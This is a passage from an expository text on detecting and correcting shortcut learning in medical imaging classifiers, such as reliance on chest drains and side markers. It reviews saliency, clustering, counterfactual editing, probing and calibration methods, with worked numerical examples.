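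When there are more than two classes, the explanation also depends on whichever class is easiest to reach, which may not be the one that matters. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) gives the example of a stop sign. The network's nearest alternative is "no passing", but mistaking the sign for a 60 km/h limit would be far more dangerous. The paper's method, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous class. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a change to that class, then searches for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can vary by ε without the dangerous class scoring higher than the correct one. The guarantee covers only the named class, so the same changes might still cause the network to mistake the stop sign for something else.

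The proof does not show whether an explanation is medically sound, whatever ε or class is chosen. In the miniature pneumothorax model, *z* = −2 + 1·*L* + 3·*D*, an untreated patient's film shows the lung's edge but no drain, and the model answers "no pneumothorax". With *D* held at 0, the logit cannot rise above −1 whatever *L* is, so the missing drain is a proved, minimal explanation of the answer. A radiologist would see at once that a missing drain is no reason to call a lung healthy, but only because the feature is named. For a network that works on pixels, the same proof would yield a list of positions on the film, and someone would still have to work out that a drain would appear there.

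## Finding out whether the model relies on artefacts of the data

In 2020, several research groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network in the same way to find out what such classifiers had learned.

The usual training data made it easy for a model to learn shortcuts. The 408 films of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific papers and from various websites, while the 112,120 films of other patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even the style of the letter that marks the left or right side of the body, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

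The network did very well on new films from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on films from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the network was too complex, but simpler models did no better. They also tested whether the drop came from infected patients in Spain with normal-looking lungs, but the gap remained when a film counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Collecting all the films in one region didn't solve the problem either, since a network trained on the Spanish films did well on those and badly on the original ones.

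The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted side markers, arrows drawn on the films, the image edges and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues then trained image generators to make films from the negative source resemble those from the positive source, and vice versa. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered films the opposite class. Together, the altered features were enough to flip the decision, though this doesn't show that each of them mattered.

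The best evidence came from changing one feature of an X-ray at a time. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers of a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray, the marker more common on positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the X-ray also raised the odds, which suggests that the network used differences in how the patients were positioned.

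### Shortcuts that survive an external test

The drop in performance in Spain was a warning, but a model that relies on a shortcut can do well in a new hospital if the same shortcut works there. Suppose that in two hospitals, 80% of COVID-19 patients are too ill to stand, so staff X-ray them in bed from the front, while 80% of other patients stand and are X-rayed from behind. A model that recognises only the direction of the X-ray would be right 80% of the time in both hospitals.

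DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the view and the patient's sex on both internal and external films, and that the two datasets shared some differences in positioning. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease, because half of it disappeared on the Spanish films and part of the rest may also have come from shortcuts. This seems plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest did. Genuine signs can also be harder to detect on films from unfamiliar equipment, so the exact share due to disease is uncertain.

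A search for shortcuts therefore has to go beyond an external test. A tester can

1. list the artefacts that could predict the label;
2. compare the model's performance on cases with and without each of them;
3. group the explanations of many cases, to find artefacts missing from the list;
4. edit a suspected cue into or out of real cases and measure the change in score;
5. probe the model's internal representations for the cue.

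### Listing suspects and comparing subgroups

Knowing how people collected the data helps identify artefacts the model might rely on. For chest X-rays, *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) lists markers that differ between hospitals or wards, the patient's age, sex and size, medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and other diseases that often accompany the target disease. In a loan archive, an artefact might be a field that staff fill in only after a customer has missed a payment.

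Chest drains are the best-known case. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a network that detected pneumothorax. The network's AUROC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

AUROC measures how a model ranks diseased films against healthy ones, so the result depends on which films the tester pairs. The miniature model from the start, *z* = −2 + 1·*L* + 3·*D*, gives these results:

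| Diseased film | Healthy film | Scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and drain | Neither | 0.88 and 0.12 | 1 |
| Edge only | Neither | 0.27 and 0.12 | 1 |
| Edge and drain | Drain only | 0.88 and 0.73 | 1 |
| Edge only | Drain only | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0 |

The model ranks every pair correctly except in the last row, where the healthy film shows a drain and the diseased film does not. A tester who compares diseased and healthy films only within each group, with drains or without, would find nothing wrong.

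This makes one of Pedersen and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without. Each group contained both diseased and healthy films, so the gap could be small even if the model relied heavily on drains. The drain labels were also unreliable. Another network had produced those for the healthy films, and when the researchers looked at five images, three labelled as having no drain did have one.

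In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard network on chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, selected so that 75% of the films with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) showed a drain and 75% of the others did not. The network's AUROC was 0.995 on test films where the drain agreed with the disease and 0.226 where it contradicted it. In the second set, it usually gave a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax a higher score than a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain. That set held only about 50 films, but chance is unlikely to explain an AUROC so far below 0.5.

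### Sorting explanations into clusters

Subgroup comparisons work only for artefacts that somebody has thought of. Researchers call a model's reliance on an unnoticed cue a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Someone who checks a few saliency maps can miss this, because the photographs they check may not have the tag.

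Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, in 2019 to examine the explanations of a whole dataset at once. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure:

1. Compute a saliency map for every case with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the model's output among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.
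2. Calculate how similar each pair of maps is.
3. Link similar maps in a graph, and use the graph to give each map a few coordinates that place strongly linked maps close together.
4. Sort the maps into clusters by these coordinates, and look at examples from each cluster.

One common measure of the similarity between maps *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

*s* = exp(−‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖² / 2σ²)

where the user chooses σ. Suppose each map records only how much of the importance falls on the side marker and how much on the lungs. Two films have the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), and a third has (0.1, 0.9). With σ = 0.3, the first two maps have a similarity of 0.89, but the first and third have a similarity of only 0.0008. SpRAy would put the first two films in one cluster and the third in another, and a radiologist who looked at the first cluster would see that the model was reading the marker.

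The coordinates in step 3 come from the matrix *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *S* holds the similarities, *D* is a diagonal matrix holding each map's total similarity to the others, and *I* is the identity matrix. If the graph splits into groups with no links between them, the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues can be chosen to be constant within each group, which makes the groups easy to separate.

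Delzer and Bender demonstrate SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. It found one cluster in which the classifier had used the colour and another in which it had used the shape. This case is easy because the colour is obvious and the groups are equally large. In their harder tests, SpRAy struggled with complex features and with very small groups. Small groups are common when a shortcut is strong, because few cases break the pattern. A person also has to recognise what the maps in a cluster have in common, which is difficult if the cue is a slight blur or a trace of a particular scanner.

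### When the user does not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal an artefact to someone who has not been told about it. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with the tag on every X-ray of a child before puberty.

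To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to the artefact's class. They called a network spurious if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

They then compared saliency maps by structural similarity. Some of the results for tagged hand X-rays were:

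| Maps compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on a tagged film, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged film, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks on an untagged film | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was on the film, but they did so almost as strongly for networks that did not rely on it. A user could therefore reject a sound model. All the methods performed poorly when the artefact was a blurred background, even if the tester knew about it.

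The last row represents a user who has no tagged films to examine. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. This is clear for guided backpropagation, whose maps barely differed between the two networks. It is less obvious for the gradient, whose maps did differ, since they regard a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. But a user normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with, and the maps of two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much.

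They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings of a spurious classifier:

| Explanation shown | Participants not warned | Participants warned about possible artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
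| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates images with a concept from images without it. It then measures how the score for a class changes along that direction. Someone has to name the concept beforehand, so TCAV suits a user who already suspects the artefact. The only participants who rejected the spurious classifier were those who had been warned and had seen TCAV results.

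Explanations made unwarned participants slightly more doubtful, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3. Part of this may have been general suspicion, because influential training images lowered the rating of a normal classifier by the same amount. The title's claim that explanations "may be ineffective" seems fair.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. In an artificial test, saliency maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the similarity table, while ideal maps scored 1.000. They propose training a second classifier to judge from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. If this second classifier is right only half the time, the explanations probably carry no usable information about the artefact.

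For each artefact, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. When the artefact was a vertical stripe, the classifier distinguished spurious from normal networks with 83% accuracy using saliency maps and 88% using influential training images. With saliency maps for images from the stripe's class that lacked the stripe, it was still 90% accurate.

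Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain substantial information about artefacts in a form that people cannot see. This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because the second classifier had learned from dozens of networks known to rely on the same artefact. A hospital with one network and an unknown artefact has no such examples.

### Editing the cue and measuring the score

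Once there is a suspect, editing gives the most direct evidence that the model relies on it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the effect of a cue on an image *x* as

Δ = *z*(*x*) − *z*(*x* without the cue)

where *z* is the logit of the class that the model originally predicted. For the drain in the miniature, Δ is 3. Wang and Lu discard a pair of images if the edit failed to remove the cue, substantially changed anything else or left conspicuous traces. These checks are necessary because, as in deletion tests, the edit itself can disturb the network. Editing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did, is a useful control.

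A side marker is easy to cut out of an X-ray, but adding a disease takes an image generator. Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod, which adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a short text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass". A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited films, and they judged 93% of the 800 realistic. Six of the eight findings tested appeared in 89% to 99% of the films meant to show them. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers left them out of the later experiments.

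Cooke and colleagues then added one finding at a time to normal films and tested four existing models on the edited films. The models' scores also rose for findings that had not been added. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned, in part, to recognise ill patients in general, perhaps because patients with one disease often have others.

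Some of this rise may be correct. When the prompt asked for fluid in the lungs, RoentMod also enlarged the heart in 92% of films, compared with 35% to 50% for other prompts. A prediction of an enlarged heart then matches the film. The enlarged hearts cannot easily explain why fluid in the lungs also affected the score for a hernia. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may contain changes that people cannot see. They also did not mix real films into the radiologists' test, so the 93% may be optimistic.

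Edited films can also help correct a model. Cooke and colleagues trained a network on real films and edited versions of them. Its AUROC in internal tests was 3% to 19% higher than that of an existing network trained only on real films from the same collection. In external tests, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six diseases. The existing network came from a public software library, so other differences in training may have contributed. The new network also acquired a mild reverse shortcut. It tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, because every edited film had only one added finding.

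### Probing the internal representations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect something from a network's internal representations. If it can detect the drain, the network has encoded the drain but may not use this information in its decision. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens job applications and represents the applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

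Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to successive stages of MedCLIP's image network and trained each to detect disease. For pneumothorax, the probes' confidence, measured as the score's distance from 0.5, stayed low through the early stages and rose sharply from the thirteenth. In earlier experiments with planted artefacts, small, local cues had affected the later stages of a network, while noise spread over the whole image had affected the earlier ones. They therefore interpret the late rise as consistent with reliance on chest drains. This is weak evidence, because the lung's edge is also a local pattern and might well produce the same rise.

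Probes are more informative when they show how strong an artefact's signal is relative to the disease's. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, studied 20 networks that turn tissue images into representations for other classifiers to use. On 20,400 image tiles, a simple probe identified the source hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 100%, depending on the network, and distinguished tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99%.

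To find out which signal was stronger, they measured two distances for each tile:

- *a*, the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same tissue type from a different hospital;
- *b*, the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the other tissue type from the same hospital.

The index, CRoMa, is (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *a*). If *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.20, the index is −0.2, which means tiles from the same hospital resemble each other more than tiles of the same tissue do. The median index ranged from −0.44 for the worst network to 0.20 for the best, and 7 of the 20 networks had negative medians. In every network, at least about 9% of tiles had an index of zero or below.

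Grisi and colleagues then trained classifiers on datasets in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis more and more strongly. Networks with a higher median index lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three benchmarks. On hospitals or cohorts left out of training, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.85. This is good evidence that a hospital can estimate the risk of a shortcut before it trains a classifier. But the simpler probe was nearly as good for ranking networks, because its accuracy at identifying the hospital had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the median index. Both the index and the probe need labels for the artefact, so they cannot find unknown artefacts.

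Fel and colleagues address unknown artefacts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. They trained one with 12,288 features on the representations of chest X-rays and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described each feature and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a cue that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax.

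Thirty-eight features scored 8 or more, including chest drains, heart monitor leads, printed text and side markers, and the black borders of the image. The language model had no drain labels, and the rating prompt was about spurious cues in general. The method therefore helps a user who does not know what to look for. But it can flag only cues that the autoencoder isolates and the language model identifies as irrelevant, and either step could miss a subtle trace left by the scanner.

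### Correcting a model that uses a shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting better training data, with films taken and processed as they will be in the hospitals where people will use the model. If this is not possible, developers can try to correct the model. The main remedies differ in what they change and what they need:

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting groups | How much each combination of disease and artefact counts in training | Artefact labels, and some cases of every combination |
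| Retraining the last layer | How the model combines its internal features | A small set with equal numbers of every combination |
| Removing the feature | The internal representation, or the model's sensitivity to part of it | A way to locate the artefact in the representation |
| Adding edited cases | The training data | An image editor and an expert to label the results |
| Calibrating by prevalence | The final scores | The artefact status of every new case |

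Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several remedies on networks that detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs. They chose training films in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on the original test films, on a balanced set where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and on an inverted set where the training pattern was reversed. They also measured how often a probe could tell the patient's sex from the part of the representation used for diagnosis, where 50% is guessing:

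| Remedy | AUROC, original | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, inverted | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial training, which penalises traces of sex | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Reweighting, by repeating the rare combinations | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Reweighting, plus separating sex from diagnosis | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

Reweighting did nearly as well as the more elaborate combination here. For eye scans with a planted artefact, however, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the inverted set, compared with 0.90 for reweighting alone. Reweighting left the patient's sex fairly easy to identify, but the network's result on the inverted set shows that it relied on sex much less.

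To correct for the chest-drain shortcut, Kina and Petersen propose calibrating by prevalence. If 75% of the training films with a drain show a pneumothorax and only 25% of those without do, a network trained in the usual way adjusts its scores to these rates. Converting each score to odds and dividing by the odds of pneumothorax in the film's group (3 with a drain, 1/3 without) undoes this adjustment. A score of 0.60 with a drain then becomes 0.33, and a score of 0.40 without one becomes 0.67, which reverses the order of the two patients. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group, weighting the cases as if both groups had the same prevalence.

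These were the average results for one type of network over ten training runs:

| Remedy | AUROC, drain agrees with disease | AUROC, drain contradicts disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Removing the drain from the representation by adversarial training | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Calibrating by prevalence | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The large improvement from calibration is strong evidence that the network had also learned something about the disease itself. In the miniature example, subtracting 3 from the logit of every film with a drain leaves −2 + 1·*L*, which ranks all the films correctly. A model that computed −2 + 4·*D* would give every film the same logit after a similar correction, because it has learned nothing about the lung. Calibration's advantage over adversarial training is less certain, because each figure comes from about 50 test films,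 so an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07.

The method also requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain. A detector could do this automatically, but its mistakes would carry over into the diagnosis. Kina and Petersen labelled their data using a drain detector with an AUROC of 0.84 and kept only the films on which it was most confident. A hospital would also have to diagnose the patients whose films gave less confident results.

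Retraining the last layer may have done poorly because there was too little data. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, so if only 12 training films show an untreated collapse, the set can contain only 12 films of each of the four combinations, or 48 in all. Delzer and Bender compared remedies when data were scarce in this way and found that those based on explanations generally did better than reweighting groups or retraining the last layer.

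Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent remedy in their comparison. It edits each image until the model's prediction changes, and an expert then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. For example, erasing a drain from an X-ray of a collapsed lung may change the prediction to "healthy", but the lung is still collapsed, so training on the edited X-ray discourages the model from depending on the drain. Unlike reweighting, this works even if the original data contain no untreated patients. Bender helped to develop the method, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

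Fel and colleagues trained a classifier with a penalty for relying on the features that the language model had flagged. In their training data, every film with a pneumothorax showed a drain and no other film did. Without the penalty, the classifier was right on 33.3% of films in its worst group. Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that figure. Each group had only 25 test films, so small differences mean little, and 56% is not much better than guessing between two answers. The researchers also used drain labels to select the films for locating the shortcut and to tune the method, so the procedure was not fully independent of those labels.

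Whether a remedy works may also depend on the stage of the network at which it acts. In experiments with birds and cars on misleading backgrounds, Wang and Lu replaced the part of the internal representation at the cue's location with its counterpart from an edited image without the cue. This removed most of the cue's effect at early stages but little at late ones, because the information had spread to other locations. For example, if removing a drain from the film lowers the logit from 2 to −1, replacing the representation at the drain's location might lower it to −0.7 at an early stage (90% of the effect) but only to 1.7 at a late stage (10%). A late correction confined to that location could therefore fail, although retraining the last layer might still work because it uses the whole representation.

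### Testing the corrected model

A corrected model needs testing on cases where the artefact contradicts the disease. In Müller and Berens's study, the uncorrected network did equally well on the original and balanced test sets, and only the inverted set revealed the shortcut.

The tester should also check the cases where the artefact matches the disease, because a remedy can overcorrect. Kina and Petersen calibrated a classifier based on MedSigLIP, a large pre-trained medical model. Calibration raised its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.87 in cases where the presence of a drain did not match the presence of the disease, but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.76 in cases where it did.

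These tests need enough cases of the rare combinations. If a model is right on 20 of 25 untreated patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 61% to 91%. If it is right on 320 of 400, the range is about 76% to 84%. Delzer and Bender found that the same shortage makes it hard to choose between remedies or tune their settings, because the validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data. A hospital should therefore set aside some untreated patients for the final test and not use them to choose the remedy.

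Repeating the edit shows whether the correction worked for the reason intended. If erasing the drain lowered the logit by 3 before the correction and lowers it by 0.2 afterwards, the model now relies on the drain much less, even if a probe can still detect the drain. The tester should then search again for other artefacts, because a model that can no longer use the drain may start relying on the heart-monitor leads, which are also more common on films of patients already under treatment.

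## Comparing what the model has learned with what the field knows

A hospital that has corrected every artefact it found may have missed others, so it still doesn't know whether the patterns its classifier uses are signs of disease. Showing that they are requires corroboration from outside the model and its training data, such as anatomy, laboratory measurements or patients from elsewhere.

Plausibility is easy to mistake for corroboration. A radiologist who finds a saliency map convincing might find a map from an untrained network just as convincing. Corroborating the pattern behind the map requires testing a prediction that would probably fail if the pattern were an artefact. An implausible pattern can also be genuine, if it is a sign that no doctor has noticed before.

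### Weighing a finding

A finding supports "the model uses a genuine pattern" over "the model uses an artefact" only as far as it is likelier under the first. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × *P*(finding | genuine) / *P*(finding | artefact)

Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose a hospital thinks it equally likely that its pneumothorax detector relies on the lung's edge or on an artefact, most probably the chest drain. It then makes two findings, with these invented probabilities:

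| Finding | If genuine | If artefact | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "genuine" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.50 |
| The saliency map falls on the lung | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| The score stays the same after someone edits out the drain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.93 |

The first finding, the map, raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, a probability of 0.60. The second raises them to 13.5, a probability of about 0.93. The map adds little because drains and monitor leads often lie across the lung, so a model that uses them may well produce the same map. A map that missed the lung would have been more informative. Its probabilities under the two hypotheses are 0.1 and 0.4, a ratio of 0.25, which would have lowered the probability from 0.50 to 0.20.

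Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two findings are independent under each explanation. Suppose that every artefact model that passes the editing test also has a saliency map that highlights the lung, perhaps because it relies on monitor leads. Among artefact models with such a map, the chance of passing is then 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, and the final probability is 0.89. The error is much larger when testers count near-copies as separate evidence. If they multiply the ratios for ten similar saliency maps, each with a ratio of 1.5, the calculated probability rises from 0.50 to 0.98, though the last nine maps add almost no evidence.

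The starting odds matter too. If nearly every diseased film in the archive shows a drain, the hospital might start at 10%, and the same two findings would raise that figure only to 60%.

Nobody knows such probabilities exactly, but even rough estimates help to compare kinds of corroboration. From weakest to strongest, these are usually overlap with regions that experts mark, agreement with named clinical concepts, experts' reading of counterfactuals, recurrence in independently collected data, and new predictions that a measurement or experiment confirms. A weaker kind can still provide better evidence than a stronger one if it is tested more carefully.

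### Regions on the image

The usual measure of overlap is the area that both the map and the expert mark, divided by the area that either marks. If an expert marks 300 pixels, the map highlights 200 and they share 100, the overlap is 100/400, or 0.25. Overlap also needs a comparison with chance. If the lungs fill 40% of a chest X-ray, a random map puts about 40% of its brightness on them.

Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, compared a model's attention with outlined tissues. They trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in stained slices of pancreas from 100 living donors, 35 of whom had the disease. The best set of networks reached an AUROC of 0.956 on 25 donors kept back for testing. The researchers then looked at the patches with the highest attention, noted which tissues recurred, and trained another network to outline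 those tissues on every slide.

Attention to the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin and glucagon, was highest on slides stained for those hormones. This agrees with what diabetes specialists know, but it is weak support because the researchers chose the tissues after seeing where the attention fell. The results for fat cells were harder to interpret. Fat cells received more attention in donors without diabetes when one staining technique was used, but more in donors with diabetes when the other was used. Klein and colleagues warn against comparing the two techniques directly.

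They also note that such maps show which regions are important but not why, so they measured the tissue itself and found smaller islets and larger clusters of fat cells in donors with diabetes. These measurements are better evidence than the overlap because another laboratory can repeat them on new tissue without using the networks.

### Named concepts

A concept test asks whether the model responds to something that experts have a name for. TCAV, one of the methods in the dog-breed study, uses example films to find the direction *v* that points towards a concept in the network's internal representation *h*. The sensitivity of the logit *z* for a film *x* is

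*S*(*x*) = ∇*z*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*

The sensitivity *S* is the rate at which the logit rises as the representation moves towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's films for which *S* is positive. If *S* for the lung's edge is positive on 170 of 200 pneumothorax films, the score is 0.85. The tester then repeats the calculation with directions learned from random sets of images. If these random directions score between 0.4 and 0.6, chance is an unlikely explanation for 0.85. If they also reach 0.85, the result is uninformative.

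A high score can still come from an artefact. If most of the example films that show the lung's edge also show a drain, the direction *v* will point partly towards drains, and the score can be high even when the model relies on drains rather than on the edge that radiologists look for. The examples should therefore include untreated patients, who have no drain. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that barely changes the logit can score as high as one that determines the classification.

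Once features have been named, researchers can check the descriptions against existing records. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for a model that predicts protein structure. A sparse autoencoder split the model's internal representation into features, and an automated describer put each into words. For example, if a feature responds to the amino acids that hold a zinc atom, it should be active unusually often at sites that biologists have catalogued as zinc-binding.

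The researchers tested 17 features. Every description named the right type of building block, which was 6 to 85 times as common where the feature was active. They expected this because the describer had seen those building blocks highlighted. The claims about context, such as zinc binding, were a harder test, and 11 of the 16 that could be tested held. The result didn't change when the researchers left out the proteins that the describer had seen. The five failures show how easily a fluent description can be wrong. However, the researchers note that a failed description doesn't prove that the feature has no meaning.

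### Five skin-cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

Concept tests detect only the concepts someone thought to name. In a more open method, experts look at counterfactual images and describe whatever has changed. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this method in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two consumer smartphone apps. The audit appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

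For each classifier and each of two image collections, the researchers trained an image generator to turn a picture into two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing the two versions with each other, instead of with the original, guards against changes that the generator makes to every picture. The researchers also trained the generator to change only features that affected the classifier's output. Otherwise, a generator that had learned what melanoma looks like might produce a textbook melanoma for any classifier.

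*Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of generated retinal images, reports that eye specialists could hardly tell the images from real ones. This realism makes the images easier for experts to read, but it comes from the generator and is not evidence that the classifier uses the right signs.

Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs of skin images in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described every difference in their own words. Over thousands of images, these were some of the results:

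| Difference | Effect on the classifiers | Dermatologists' view |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for one classifier on magnified images, a type it had not seen in training | Sign of melanoma |
| Irregular network of pigment | Used by three of the five on magnified images | Sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Either direction, depending on the classifier | May reflect age or sun exposure, but in no established guideline |
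| Pinker surrounding skin | Either direction, depending on the classifier | No established meaning |

The classifiers relied on some recognised signs and on some patterns that probably came from how the photographs were taken. To test the effect of a pink tint, DeGrave and colleagues digitally shifted the colour of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker lowered one classifier's melanoma score by as much as 0.17 and raised another's. At least one of the two must be using the tint incorrectly, and the tint can change with the lighting or the camera.

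Darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, most noticeably the one trained only on light skin. It is unclear from the images whether skin tone or lighting caused this, since the generator may change both together. DeGrave and colleagues point out that either would be a concern, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

This is strong evidence about the differences the dermatologists noticed, but they could not report changes too subtle to see, even those that changed the score greatly. Agreement with experts also does not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma, the app that agreed best with the dermatologists, was less accurate than some of the other classifiers.

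### New patients and new measurements

If a pattern also appears in data that other people collected, it is unlikely to be due to peculiarities of the first archive. However, an artefact can also appear in both sources if they share a practice, such as when two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, so the second source should use different equipment and routines.

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The classifier's developers had trained it on samples from 81 people. Nine internal features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine varied with fragment length. Earlier research had linked the disease to chemical marks on the DNA, but not to fragment length. The researchers then tested the fragment-length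 pattern on other patients.

Goodfire then built a simple model from fragment lengths alone and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort. Its AUROC was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). A similar model built from the chemical marks reached 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). Fragment length therefore seems to carry some information in the second cohort, but 25 people are too few to establish that it works better than the marks. The model that combined all the feature types could not detect Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which suggests that it had not learned a pattern common to all brain disease. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might still be an artefact of data collection. For example, if staff stored patients' blood for longer than other people's before processing it, that alone could make the lengths differ.

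Confirmation by a different kind of measurement is stronger still, because an artefact of one instrument is unlikely to appear on another. A study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), published in *Nature* in June 2026, has begun to provide this. According to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Ziad Obermeyer's team trained and tested a network on more than 440,000 recordings from about 180,000 Swedish patients to predict sudden cardiac death. The network classified 2.2% of patients as high-risk, and 7% of that group died this way each year, compared with 4.6% of patients flagged by the standard ultrasound measure. The signal also predicted risk in data from the United States and Taiwan.

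The researchers then trained a second network to redraw a low-risk patient's ECG step by step until the first network scored it as high-risk. Cardiologists already knew many of the features that changed, but one was new, a slight slurring in lead aVL. Patient Care Online (2026) locates the slurring at the end of the R wave, the tall spike of each heartbeat. Slurring could mean that the electrical signal breaks up as it crosses the heart muscle, which scar tissue can cause. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse scarring.

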